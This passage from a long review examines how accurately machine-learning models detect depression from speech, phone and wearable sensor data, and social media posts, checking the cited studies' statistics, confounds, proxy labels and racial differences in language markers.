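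The best accuracies from individual studies ranged from 0.29 to 0.99. Maran and colleagues estimated that about 97% of this variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, but they could explain little of it. Accuracy was significantly related to the choice of speech features and algorithm, but not to sample size, language, dataset or validation method. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning using speech samples in depression*, had earlier obtained a higher pooled accuracy of 0.87, but from only eight studies, all journal papers on deep learning.

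Maran and colleagues rated 50 of the 105 studies they reviewed as having a high risk of bias in at least one respect. Only 23 studies included all enrolled participants in the analysis. In 85, it was unclear whether the interval between the recording and the depression assessment was appropriate. A PHQ score from a month before the recording may not reflect the speaker's state of mind when recorded.

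Fisher and colleagues were stricter about labels. They left out studies that used only social media text, partly because annotators often label people as depressed based on the same posts given to the model. Of the 129 remaining results, 73 came from DAIC-WOZ, E-DAIC or related data. Accuracy was highest for structured clinical interviews, at 0.84, compared with 0.75 for answers to open-ended questions and an average of 0.70 in the two studies of conversations with therapists. Fisher and colleagues suggest that direct questions about mood draw out clearer signs of depression. Traditional classifiers and newer models based on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, both averaged 0.81.

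The supplement to *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* gives quality ratings for the 56 results from outside the DAIC group. Twenty-two failed the sample-size criterion of at least 100 participants, and three lacked a validated measure of depression. The balance criterion was easy to meet, because a study failed only if one group was more than ten times the size of another. No criterion specifically covered whether the same speaker appeared in both training and test data.

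Some of the pooled numbers are also wrong. One model used emails from 4,070 cancer patients, 127 of whom were depressed. Its accuracy was 92.5%, but it detected only 13% of the depressed patients. Fisher and colleagues entered its precision, the share of flagged patients who were depressed, as 0.93, but its sensitivity and specificity imply a precision of about 0.08. Excluding the study lowers pooled precision only from 0.78 to 0.77.

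Another mistake has the opposite effect, lowering pooled balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity). The reported figure was 0.71, which corresponds to a J of 0.42. One of the 16 studies behind it has a recorded specificity of 0.04, which is impossible given its accuracy of 0.69 and sensitivity of 0.55. Without that study, pooled balanced accuracy is 0.74.

### Averaging studies that share participants

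A meta-analysis is useful because different studies usually make different chance errors, which tend to cancel out. If the studies test their models on the same people, many of those errors are the same. Suppose a model classifies 80% of the 47 people in the DAIC-WOZ test set correctly. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 47), or about 0.058, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11 percentage points on either side. Averaging 35 such results from 35 separate groups would narrow this to about 2 points. When results are related, the variance of their average is instead

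(σ² / k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where σ is the standard error of one result, k is the number of results, and ρ is the correlation between them. If 35 papers all use the same 47 people and ρ is 0.5, the interval is still about 8 points on either side. If the models all find the same people easy or hard, so that ρ is close to 1, the other 34 papers add almost nothing.

Maran and colleagues' method allows for related results within a paper but treats different papers as independent, so their interval for best accuracy, 0.79 to 0.83, is probably too narrow. Reusing a dataset also gives researchers more chances to find a model that happens to suit the people in it. *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2026) lists four papers on DAIC-WOZ with F1 scores of 0.74, 0.75, 0.88 and 0.99. The papers used different inputs and perhaps different versions of F1, but differences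 between patients can't explain the spread because all four drew on the same 189 people.

Fisher and colleagues reduced this problem by pooling one result per dataset, so dozens of papers on DAIC-WOZ counted about once. Some overlap remained because one pooled study combined DAIC-WOZ, E-DAIC and EATD. Their accuracy of 0.80 is close to the 0.81 for speech, which suggests that reusing datasets has not raised the average much. But both figures use the best model from each study, so chance probably inflated both.

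The average is also a poor guide to accuracy in any one setting. Fisher and colleagues estimated how much true accuracy varies between datasets. If it follows a bell curve on the log-odds scale, as is usually assumed, the middle 95% of datasets would have accuracies between about 51% and 94%. A clinic with a new group of patients could expect a result anywhere in that range, even if its patients resembled the participants in these studies.

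## How well do phones and wearables detect depression?

A speech model can only assess people while they talk. Phones and watches record location, movement, heart rate and phone use all day, which could make them better suited to following one person over months. But a model has to infer mood from these signals, and people stay at home, sleep badly or miss calls for many reasons besides depression.

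### From raw signals to features

Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, collected about 400 GPS readings per person per day through a mood-tracking app. Their software grouped readings within about 30 metres of each other into places. It labelled the place where a person most often was between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. as home, which would mislabel the workplaces of people who work nights. The researchers calculated 33 features for each day, such as time at home, distance travelled, the number of places visited and how closely one day resembled another. They took the average, minimum, maximum and spread of each feature over two weeks, then added 38 features for the whole two weeks, for a total of 170 per person.

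One common feature, entropy, measures how evenly people divide their time between places:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of time spent at place *i*. Someone who spends 50% of the time at home, 33% at work and 17% at a gym has an entropy of about 1.0. Someone who spends 90% at home and 5% at each of two other places has an entropy of about 0.4.

An accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes, in units of gravity. Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, combined the three readings into one number, √(x² + y² + z²) − 1, which is zero for a wrist at rest because the sensor then measures only gravity. They used it to calculate how active a person was, how often activity started and stopped, and how regular it was from day to day. Their watches also detected the pulse by shining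 light into the skin and measuring how much the blood absorbed. The gaps between heartbeats show how much the heart rate varies, and a neural network used them to estimate how long the person slept. Phone logs gave the number and length of calls, missed calls, the number of different contacts, and time spent in messaging and social media apps.

| Signal | Typical features | Why depression might change them | Other causes |
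|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Time at home, places visited, entropy | Loss of interest and fatigue keep people at home | Childcare, remote work, flu |
| Accelerometer | Steps, activity level, daily rhythm | Low energy, slowing or restlessness | Desk work, injury, bad weather |
| Heart rate and sleep | Resting rate, variability, sleep length and timing | Disturbed sleep, less exercise | Age, medication, a new baby |
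| Call, screen and app logs | Missed calls, contacts, unlocks, app time | Withdrawal from other people | Exams, a busy week at work, a switch to another app |

A model can't determine which explanation is right from the features alone. Morgado adds that the same pattern of movement can mean different things depending on a person's job, income or culture.

### Early studies and a test on thousands of people

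Much of the early work used students. StudentLife, published in 2014, followed 48 people in a programming class at Dartmouth College for ten weeks. An app on their phones detected movement, location, darkness and conversation (but not what people said), and asked them about sleep, stress and mood. In 2015 and 2016, Saeb and colleagues studied how phone location data related to the severity of depressive symptoms. Several student studies reported that such data predicted depression well, and companies began to build tracking apps based on this approach.

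Müller and colleagues tried the same method on two groups of MindDoc app users: 57 students at a single university, and 5,262 people across the United States who had downloaded the app themselves and volunteered for research. The app asked about symptoms up to three times a day for two weeks. The researchers classified people as depressed if they had at least two core symptoms, such as low mood, and two others, so the depressed group included mild cases.

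| AUC | Students | US app users |
|---|---|---|
| GPS features | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Step counts | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Demographic data, such as age and gender | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| All of these | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Among the app users, two weeks of location data predicted depression slightly worse than a short demographic questionnaire. An AUC of 0.57 is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If about half of the students were depressed, the 95% confidence interval around 0.82 would run from roughly 0.71 to 0.93, still well above 0.57. Müller and colleagues suggest that students at one university follow similar timetables and rules, so a student who stays in while everyone else goes to class stands out. Timing may also have contributed, because the students took part in the spring semester of 2020, when the pandemic closed most American campuses, while the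 app users' data ended that February.

Training models on people with similar lives didn't make GPS more informative. The researchers trained separate models for subgroups defined by characteristics such as age, gender and education, and the models' AUCs averaged 0.52. Grouping people by how they moved or keeping only those with the most GPS data didn't help either. The original model did no worse for most minorities than for everyone else, though rural users were repeatedly among the groups with the lowest AUCs.

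The study fitted a new model to each group, so it tested whether the method works at all outside a campus, but not whether a model trained on students works on other adults. The large group was also not representative of the country, since about 89% of its members were under 36 and all had chosen to install an app for monitoring their mood. Depressed and non-depressed people may be harder to tell apart among such users than in the general population.

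### Pooling two studies

Another approach is to train a model on several studies at once, so that it learns from more varied people. Adler, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning for passive mental health symptom prediction*, combined StudentLife with CrossCheck, in which 61 people with schizophrenia or related disorders carried a study phone for up to a year. The researchers knew of no other public datasets of this kind.

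CrossCheck and StudentLife were hard to combine because their questions and sensor data differed. CrossCheck asked patients whether they felt depressed, but StudentLife had no matching question, so the analysis did not directly test how well depression can be detected. Only sleep quality, stress and calmness had similar questions in both studies, and too few students answered the one on calmness. CrossCheck recorded how long a phone was unlocked, while StudentLife recorded how long it was locked. CrossCheck also included sleep times, but Adler and colleagues had to estimate the students' sleep from when they locked their phones.

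Each model was tested on one person at a time after training on everyone else, and compared with a rule that always guessed the average answer in the training data. This was repeated with 432 combinations of model settings. Models trained on both studies significantly beat the rule in 4% to 20% of the combinations, depending on the question and the group, compared with 2% to 6% for models trained on one study. After correction for the number of tests, no model trained on one study significantly beat the rule.

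Pooling made a useful model easier to find, but most models were still no better than guessing the average. The best pooled models were about as accurate as the best single-study ones. The student results came from only 15 people for the sleep question and nine for the stress question, because the others had not answered often enough to be tested.

### A watch that may recognise the study

Hehlmann, Tutunji and colleagues (2026), in *Using wearable data to detect depression severity across clinical and non-clinical samples*, combined a study of 187 students in the Netherlands with one of 95 outpatients starting therapy in Trier, Germany. Both studies had used the same Garmin wristband. The model used 22 features summarising two weeks of each participant's steps, sleep and heart rate to predict who had scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9.

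Its AUC was 0.82 on the 30% of participants held out for testing. But 82 of the 95 outpatients had scored 10 or more, compared with 47 of the 187 students. This difference was partly by design, because the student study had excluded anyone who scored 14 or more at the start. Calling every outpatient depressed and every student well would have been right for 222 of the 282 people (79%), without any data from the wristband.

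The researchers made this comparison using a second model whose only input was which study a person came from, and a third that used both kinds of information. The counts below are for the 85 people in the test set.

| | Wristband only | Study only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed people flagged (of 37) | 27 | 24 | 26 |
| Others cleared (of 48) | 40 | 44 | 43 |
| Youden's J | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
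| AUC | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

By Youden's J, the wristband model detected depression no better than knowing which study each person came from. Adding the wristband data to the study label identified two more depressed people but wrongly flagged one more person without depression. The paper reports a sensitivity of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.73 for the wristband model, and concludes that it was better at identifying depression than at ruling it out. But the paper's own counts give a sensitivity of 0.73 (27 of 37) and a specificity of 0.83 (40 of 48), which supports the opposite conclusion.

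A model could use the wristband data to identify which study a person came from. The outpatients were 30 on average and the students 24, even though the researchers had chosen the students to match the outpatients in age. When Hehlmann and colleagues adjusted for age, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.71. People in the depressed group also woke at about 7:15 on average and the others at about 8:30, which may have more to do with student life than with good mental health. Average daily steps were almost identical, at about 6,300.

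After the age adjustment, one of the most influential features was how much a person's bedtime varied, but its influence was probably an artefact. The average bedtimes in the paper work out at about 12:30 p.m. for the non-depressed group and 3:30 p.m. for the depressed group. Averaging clock times on either side of midnight as ordinary numbers produces times like these. A person who falls asleep at 11:30 p.m. one night and 12:30 a.m. the next gets an average bedtime of noon and a very large variation, although the two times are only an hour apart. The feature therefore partly measures whether someone usually goes to bed near midnight.

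The labels also conflicted with some of the diagnoses. Every outpatient had a depressive disorder according to a structured interview and the treating clinician, but the 13 who scored below 10 on the questionnaire were labelled as not depressed, so a model that correctly identified their disorder would have been scored as wrong.

The researchers couldn't train on one study and test on the other because the two groups were too unbalanced. Doing so would have shown whether the wristband detected depression or only differences between the studies.

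### Where the 2% figure comes from

Few passive-sensing studies have had external validation. Morgado's figure of 2% comes from *Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) and represents one study out of 42. That study, by Spulber and colleagues, looked at activity patterns and symptom severity in patients with major depression.

The 42 studies covered several diagnosed disorders, and a little over half concerned depression. The review excluded studies of people without a diagnosis and papers from conferences, where computer scientists publish much of their work, so it could not have included the MindDoc study or StudentLife. The figure is best read as "almost none of the journal studies on patients", not as a precise rate for the whole field.

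In the same review, three-quarters of the studies had fewer than 100 participants, and 19 of the 42 recorded for a week or less, which is shorter than the two weeks that a diagnosis of depression requires. Amin, Schreynemackers and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction*, looked only for studies that had followed patients with diagnosed depression for at least 12 weeks. They found nine published from 2012 to 2022. Four reported accuracies of 81% to 91%, with higher figures for personalised models and for those that combined several signals. Only one of the nine distinguished worsening, relapse and recovery, the changes a clinician following a patient would want to know about.

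### One model for everyone, or one for each person

General models are trained on many people and then applied to someone new, while personal models are trained on one person's history to predict how that person will feel later. Personal models usually look more accurate, but they have an advantage unrelated to the sensors, since their training data includes how the person usually feels.

Suppose that people's usual scores on a questionnaire differ with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that each person's score varies around their own usual level with a standard deviation of 3. A rule that always predicts the person's usual score then explains

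5² / (5² + 3²) = 74%

of all the variation in scores without any data from a phone or watch. A personal model is useful only if it does better than this rule.

In a study by Taylor and colleagues, accuracy at predicting mood fell from 78.7% to 59.4% when the model had no earlier data from the person, according to *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* (Akre-Bhide, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). Part of that drop probably came from no longer having information about the person's usual mood.

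Their own study trained general models on data from 195 people and tested them on 50 others. It focused on anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel interest or pleasure, and recruited people with moderate to severe depression. Participants wore an Apple Watch and answered 15 short questions five times a day during three eight-day periods. The models used sensor data from the last 15 minutes to three hours, sometimes with data on the previous night's sleep, to predict answers such as whether the person felt at all sad.

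The AUCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.59, and 12 of the 15 were significantly better than chance. The highest was for feeling energetic. Sadness reached 0.57, or 0.71 when the researchers counted only the answers "not at all" and "extremely", so most of the difficulty was with the answers in between. These figures are slightly inflated because, for each question, the researchers tried ten combinations of time window and sleep data and reported the one that worked best on the 50 test participants. The confidence intervals come from resampling those participants' answers, so they leave out the uncertainty about how other people would differ. Everyone in the study was depressed, so the results concern the detection of passing feelings, not of the disorder.

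For someone who hasn't answered the questions before, a model should at least beat chance. Once they have answered for a few days, the model can also be compared with simply predicting their usual answer, but Akre-Bhide and colleagues didn't make that comparison.

A smaller study of students also lacks this comparison. In *Detection of Depressive Symptoms in College Students Using Multimodal Passive Sensing Data*, Borelli, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 28 students a ring, a smartwatch and a phone app, and had them fill in the PHQ-9 every week for about five months. The model predicted whether each week's score was above 4, a much lower cut-off than the usual 10. It was right for 75 of the 101 test weeks (74%), while labelling every week "not depressed" would have been right for 59%. The abstract reports an F1 score of 0.744, but the counts in the paper give 0.70 for the weeks with symptoms.

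These 101 weeks came from the 28 students, whose other weeks were apparently used for training. If a student is on the same side of the cut-off in four weeks out of five, always predicting that student's usual result would be right 80% of the time. As with speaker leakage in speech studies, a model could approach this accuracy by recognising a student's typical heart rate or sleeping pattern, without detecting any change in mood.

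Schreynemackers and colleagues asked 15 adults with recurrent depression to wear a Samsung watch for up to a year and to rate two core symptoms from 0 to 10 every evening. Eleven completed enough ratings. For each of them, the researchers trained separate models on at least 60 days of data and tested them on the following weeks. They compared the models with an appropriate baseline, the person's own average rating during the training period.

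A simple linear model beat this baseline for eight of the eleven people, and a random forest beat it for a slightly different eight. Most of the gains were small. The linear model reduced the average error by 0.05 to 1.23 points on a 20-point scale, and for six of the eight people by less than a quarter of a point, which is probably too small a difference for anyone to notice in a patient's mood.

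The model improved most on the baseline for a person whose past average was a very poor guide to later ratings, probably because their symptoms had shifted during the year. Unlike the baseline, the model also had the date and how long the person had been in the study, so it could follow a gradual trend without the watch data. Some of its other inputs were not passive, since participants recorded short answers to questions each day and the model used the sound of their voices. The study didn't compare the model with an average of the last week's ratings, which would have been a harder baseline to beat.

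Before the study, Schreynemackers and colleagues decided that a useful personal model should explain at least 30% of the variation in ratings, with an average error below one point. No participant's model met both conditions, so they instead tested whether each model predicted ratings better than the person's average did. They caution that beating the average does not mean a model is accurate enough for clinical use.

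The models also relied on different signals for different people. One person's linear model drew mostly on app use, while heart rate variability mattered more for two others. This fits the idea that depression changes each person's behaviour differently, which would explain why general models do badly. But with 130 features and at most a year of ratings per person, some of the differences must be noise. Personal models are also no help with screening, because a new patient would first have to complete months of ratings to train the model.

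### Missing data and different devices

The published results come from people who kept their devices charged and switched on. Müller and colleagues excluded 37 of the 94 students who completed their survey, and more than a third of the American app users, for having fewer than 1,000 GPS readings. Akre-Bhide and colleagues analysed 245 of their 342 participants. Shen and colleagues describe one study of adolescents that lost about 68% of its data because participants forgot to wear the device, needed to charge it, or found it irritated their skin. Only six of the 42 studies in their review reported how much data was missing.

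Data often goes missing for reasons connected to the illness. Someone who is getting worse may stop charging the watch or delete the app, so the record can end when they are most ill. Hehlmann and colleagues kept only outpatients with valid data on at least half of the days for every feature. However, the outpatients they excluded were slightly younger and less depressed than those they kept. The long studies collected by Amin and colleagues reported either how many people finished or how consistently they used the technology, but not both.

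Researchers commonly handle gaps in the data in two ways, and both cause problems. They can fill the gaps with typical values, such as the person's average, which makes a day in bed without the watch look like an ordinary day. Or they can give the model the gaps as a feature. In Borelli and colleagues' study, the time students spent not wearing their devices was among the five most useful predictors. Schreynemackers and colleagues also found that missing data contributed noticeably to the linear model for four people. Missing data may be a real sign of withdrawal, but it also depends on the battery life, reminders and payments in a particular study. Borelli's students could earn up to $660 for taking part, and patients who receive nothing would probably leave their watches off more often for reasons unrelated to mood.

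Studies also measure the same feature differently. Sleep duration came from heartbeats in the year-long study, from phone locking in Adler and colleagues' version of StudentLife, and from Apple's software in the anhedonia study. Several of the long studies that Amin and colleagues reviewed could record light exposure only on Android phones. Garmin's data don't show exactly when a person was wearing the device, so a low step count might mean that the person walked little or wasn't wearing it. Optical heart-rate sensors may also be less accurate and lose more data on some skin tones.

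Most consumer devices use secret formulas to turn raw signals into features. Apple's estimate of the energy a person burns at rest was among the most important inputs in the anhedonia study, although it has no obvious connection to depression. Akre-Bhide and colleagues point out that the estimate differs between men and women, so the models may have used it as a proxy for sex. Apple can also change the formula in a software update, which could raise or lower a patient's depression score even if the patient has not changed.

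## What can social media posts show, and about whom?

Many people describe their moods on social media, often for years and sometimes long before they see a doctor, whereas phone and watch data give only indirect evidence of mood. Researchers can also collect posts from thousands of people cheaply. But they usually know little about these people's health, so the hardest part of this work is deciding whom to label as depressed.

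### From posts to a prediction

Researchers first collect each person's posts, either from a platform's public data or from an archive the person agrees to share. They then remove posts that reveal the diagnosis. If someone is labeled depressed because of a tweet such as "I was diagnosed with depression today", a model given that tweet could classify them from that sentence alone. Some researchers also remove every post that contains words related to mental health.

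The simplest way to turn posts into numbers is to count words. A program called LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) has word lists for categories such as negative emotion and the first-person singular ("I", "me", "my"), and calculates the share of a person's words in each. Other programs count every common word and short phrase, usually with a weighting called TF-IDF that favours distinctive words. In its basic form, the value for a word is

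tf × ln(N / n)

where tf is how often the person uses the word, N is the number of people, and n is the number of them who use it at all. Among 1,000 people, a word that everyone uses counts for nothing, because ln 1 = 0, while each use of a word that only ten people use counts for 4.6.

Topic models find groups of words that tend to appear together, such as "begging", "knees" and "hollow", and measure how much a person uses each group. Text embeddings represent the meaning of whole posts as numbers. Researchers can add the number and timing of posts, the person's network of contacts, and features of photographs. A classifier, often a simple linear one, then uses these measures to estimate the probability that the person is depressed.

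### Four ways to label an author

The most direct method is to give people a questionnaire and ask them to share their posts. De Choudhury and colleagues did this with Twitter users recruited through crowdsourcing in *Predicting depression via social media* (2013). *Understanding Depressive Symptoms and Psychosocial Stressors on Twitter* summarises their finding that, before the onset of depression, people became less socially active, expressed more negative emotion, had more tightly clustered contacts, and wrote more about relationships, medical matters and religion. Reece and Danforth (2017) also relied on information from participants but studied Instagram photographs.

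Questionnaire studies need each participant's consent, so they tend to be small, and their results are modest. In *Head versus heart*, predictions from Facebook posts correlated at 0.31 with depression scores, compared with 0.25 for predictions from age and gender alone. Combining posts, age and gender gave 0.32 and reduced the average error from 4.63 points to 4.52.

A much cheaper method is to search for people who say publicly that they have a diagnosis. The best-known example is the Twitter dataset on depression and PTSD from a 2015 competition at the Computational Linguistics and Clinical Psychology workshop (CLPsych). *Then and Now* (Harrigian and Dredze, 2022) explains that, for the depression part, the dataset's creators searched for phrases that suggested a diagnosis, had experts check that each statement looked genuine, and ended up with 477 people. For comparison, they drew 872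 random users with a similar mix of ages and genders, which a program had estimated from their tweets. If these comparison users resembled adults worldwide, about 50 of them were depressed too. People who announce a diagnosis may also differ from the many who keep it private.

Some researchers count anyone who posts in a support forum as depressed, though worried relatives and people offering advice can post there too. Nguyen, Yates and colleagues rebuilt one such dataset from Reddit, with 6,805 members of its depression forum and 57,155 users of a general question-and-answer forum (*Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*, 2022).

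Linked medical records give a doctor's diagnosis and usually its date, but they miss people who never sought help. *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* linked the Facebook posts of 999 consenting patients to their records. The posts improved on predictions from demographic data for 18 of 21 groups of conditions, and worked particularly well for diabetes and for mental illnesses, including depression. Eichstaedt and colleagues (2018) focused on depression in a sample of 683 people. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* reports an AUC of 0.72 for that study, but the group's own announcement, quoted in *Social Impact of Psychological Research on Well-Being Shared in Social Media*, gave 0.69 and called the method "rough" screening.

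| Label | Example | People | Accuracy within the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical record | Facebook | 683 | AUC 0.69 to 0.72 |
| Public statement of diagnosis | Twitter (CLPsych) | up to 1,349 | AUC 0.71 |
| Support-forum membership | Reddit | 63,960 | AUC 0.98 |

The CLPsych figure comes from a simple word-count classifier that Harrigian and Dredze ran after removing tweets about mental health. The studies differ in their methods and how much text they had per person, so the table is only a rough comparison. Still, the highest score is for predicting forum membership, the label that has least to do with a diagnosis. Forum membership is based on what people post, so a model can predict it from their other posts.

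### Testing the models on patients

Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, tested whether models trained on such proxy labels (online behaviour that stands in for a diagnosis) could recognise real patients. They studied schizophrenia, not depression, but used the same kinds of labels.

Researchers trained one model on 861 Twitter followers of a schizophrenia support organisation, a second on 412 people who had tweeted that they had the illness, and a third on 153 people whose statements two psychiatrists had judged genuine. Each group had matched controls from Twitter. For comparison, they trained a fourth model on 68 patients diagnosed by clinical interview and 46 healthy volunteers. They then tested all four models on another 20 patients and 9 healthy volunteers.

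| Training label | AUC in cross-validation | Patients flagged (of 20) | Healthy people cleared (of 9) | AUC on these 29 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the organisation | 0.95 | 2 | 4 | 0.20 |
| States a diagnosis | 0.80 | 12 | 2 | 0.38 |
| States a diagnosis, checked by psychiatrists | 0.85 | 15 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Diagnosed in an interview | 0.76 | 14 | 8 | 0.82 |

Labelling all 29 people ill would have been right for 20 of them, which is better than any model trained on proxy labels. The model that had looked best in cross-validation did worst, with an AUC of 0.20, meaning that it usually gave healthy people higher scores than patients. In that model, words such as "mental health", "illness" and "thanks" raised a person's score, while "I'm" and swear words lowered it. It had probably learned to recognise carers, clinicians and campaigners, who also follow such organisations. It flagged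 a healthy volunteer who had joked, in the paper's paraphrase, "use my phone in day mode because I am mentally ill", and missed a patient who swore a lot.

The labels may not explain the whole drop, because the models were trained on tweets and 99% of the posts in the patient study came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues argued that the two platforms were similar enough to combine because the word vectors of patients' posts on each had a similarity of 0.98. But a similar comparison also gave 0.98 between the patients' posts and the tweets of people whose statements psychiatrists had checked, and the model trained on those tweets did no better than chance. Still, a change of platform can't easily explain why the three Twitter models performed so differently from one another. With 29 people, the 95% confidence interval around an AUC of 0.51 is wide, from about 0.28 to 0.74, but it excludes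 the 0.85 from cross-validation.

The model trained on patients also had an advantage because its test patients came from the same study. About 83% of the patients shared Facebook data, compared with 58% of the healthy volunteers, so a model could have gained some accuracy by distinguishing between the two sites.

### Moving between platforms and datasets

Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, tested depression models on platforms other than the one they were trained on and found a substantial loss of accuracy. They also found confounding factors that can make a model look better than it is. Nguyen and colleagues list some of the causes the 2020 study examined, including small samples, different proportions of depressed people, changes in language over time, and differences between people who disclose a diagnosis and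 people who don't.

Models can fail on new data even when it comes from the same platform. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on their forum dataset and tested them on two other Reddit datasets, eRisk and RSDD, in which the depressed users had stated a diagnosis. eRisk includes posts from mental-health forums, and RSDD leaves them out. They compared an ordinary model, built on the language network BERT, with one that could use only nine scores per post, one for each PHQ-9 symptom. A third model also had a tenth score that could capture any useful signal.

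| AUC after training on forum membership | Same dataset | eRisk | RSDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT model | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Nine symptom scores | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Nine symptom scores and one free score | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The ordinary model did worst where support-forum posts were missing, so it had probably learned to recognize such posts, a shortcut that predicts the label in one dataset but has nothing to do with the illness. Restricting the model to symptoms lowered its accuracy somewhat on the dataset it was trained on but raised it more on RSDD, and adding a single unrestricted score undid that gain. The ordinary model's cut-off also failed on eRisk, where its F1 score was 0.15. Flagging everyone would have scored about 0.22 if the test users had the same mix of depressed and control users as the whole dataset.

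*Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) found the same problem in models trained to sort posts into four mental-health categories, again with proxy labels. Their AUC was at least 0.98 on the original dataset, but 0.64 to 0.69 on Reddit and about 0.60 on Twitter. Their macro-F1 on Reddit was 0.30 to 0.33, compared with at most 0.25 for always choosing the same category.

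A depression model trained on one platform can sometimes work on another. In *Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization* (2022), a model trained on Facebook posts generalized to private text messages. This suggests that how researchers choose and label people can matter more than where those people write.

Labels can also become outdated, since depression comes and goes. Harrigian and Dredze collected newer tweets from the CLPsych users and tested whether a diagnosis stated years earlier was still informative. A classifier trained on tweets from 2012 to 2015 had an AUC of 0.71 on that period and 0.69 on tweets from 2018 to 2021. The drop could be small because the same people were still depressed, or because the classifier had picked up lasting differences in personality or interests. The depressed group included unusually many fans of celebrities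 such as Demi Lovato, who have talked about their mental health, and the control group's tweets included unusually many daily horoscopes. The researchers also found only 172 of the 872 controls again, compared with 444 of the 477 depressed users.

Following a person's mood over time is even harder. *Can We Assess Mental Health through Social Media and Smart Devices?* (Tsakalidis, Liakata and colleagues, 2018) found that methods based on posts and phone data barely beat the simplest baselines under realistic conditions.

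### Language markers that depended on race

One of the most reliable findings in this field is that depressed people use "I", "me" and "my" more often. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) tested whether this holds for both Black and White Americans. They recruited 868 Facebook users, half Black and half White, who filled in the PHQ-9 and shared their status updates. The two groups were similar in age and gender.

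White participants with higher PHQ-9 scores used "I" words more, but there was no relationship among Black participants. Black participants used these words more overall, and their use varied about as much as White participants' did, so a lack of variation can't explain the result. Of the 23 negative-emotion topics associated with depression in the whole sample, five were associated with it only among White participants, including self-criticism, worthlessness and despair.

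The researchers then trained models to predict PHQ-9 scores from each group's posts and tested them on both groups. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

| Model | White participants | Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on White participants, words and topics | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Trained on Black participants, words and topics | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Trained on White participants, BERT embeddings | 0.35 | 0.10 |
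| Trained on Black participants, BERT embeddings | 0.16 | 0.06 |

A correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation in scores, and 0.13 for less than 2%. A model that treats use of the word "I" as a sign of depression would also tend to score Black users too high, whatever their mood.

Training on Black participants didn't help, so the gap can't be mainly due to their absence from the training data, the usual explanation for gaps like this. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in the language of Black people, or may show in markers the researchers didn't examine, such as tone of voice. Rai also told Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, that models may need more data to learn the patterns in Black people's posts, or that stigma may keep them from showing depression on social media.

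De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, puts more weight on the setting. Facebook is public, and people who expect prejudice have good reason to hide an illness there. This explanation fits the data well, since it predicts weak results for Black users whichever group a model was trained on. It also implies that Black users' language might show markers of depression in text messages or therapy sessions, but a study of status updates can't test that.

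In *Large language models for depression prediction*, Wang (2024) attributes the weak results to the method, arguing that fine-tuning BERT would have worked much better than using its embeddings unchanged. Wang also finds it odd that models trained on Black participants did better on White ones. With about 434 people per group, that difference (0.20 versus 0.13) could easily be due to chance, although the gap between 0.39 and 0.13 could not. A weak method also doesn't explain why the results were better for White participants, unless the signs of depression in Black participants' posts are subtler.

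There are two other possible explanations. The groups had similar ages and genders, but they may have differed in income, education or how they used Facebook. The PHQ-9 may also have measured depression less accurately among Black participants, which would weaken every correlation in that group.

### Large language models

De Freitas and Wang both expect larger language models to do better, and studies from 2025 and 2026 partly support them. In *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings*, Kim, Imieye and Yin (2025) found that large language models with no special training were good at classifying posts in public datasets as depressed or not, but struggled to judge severity. Classifiers trained on embeddings of summaries written by a language model often did better at judging severity and at distinguishing depression from PTSD and anxiety. In *Depression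 Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026), nine models run on local computers performed nearly as well as models trained specifically to recognise emotions in depressive posts.

These results show that a language model can often match existing labels without being given thousands of examples. They don't overturn the findings of Ernala or Harrigian, because the labels are still annotators' judgements or come from public datasets, and matching them is different from identifying people with a diagnosis. *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (2026), a review of 135 recent papers in computational linguistics, criticises the field for relying too much on generic scores that don't measure clinical validity.

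In *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation*, Bolegave and Bhattacharya (2025) tried to make the labels more informative by having experts mark the exact words that suggested depression in 1,017 posts and assign them to 12 kinds of symptom. The researchers used these marks to check the explanations given by GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found significant differences between the models. Someone reviewing a flagged post could check such an explanation against the text, which is impossible with a score alone.

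A language model that isn't trained on proxy labels can't learn shortcuts from them, so it might avoid mistaking a charity's followers for patients. But it can only use what people post, and one of the patients whom Ernala and colleagues' models missed had written mostly about travel and hobbies.

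## How well can PTSD be detected?

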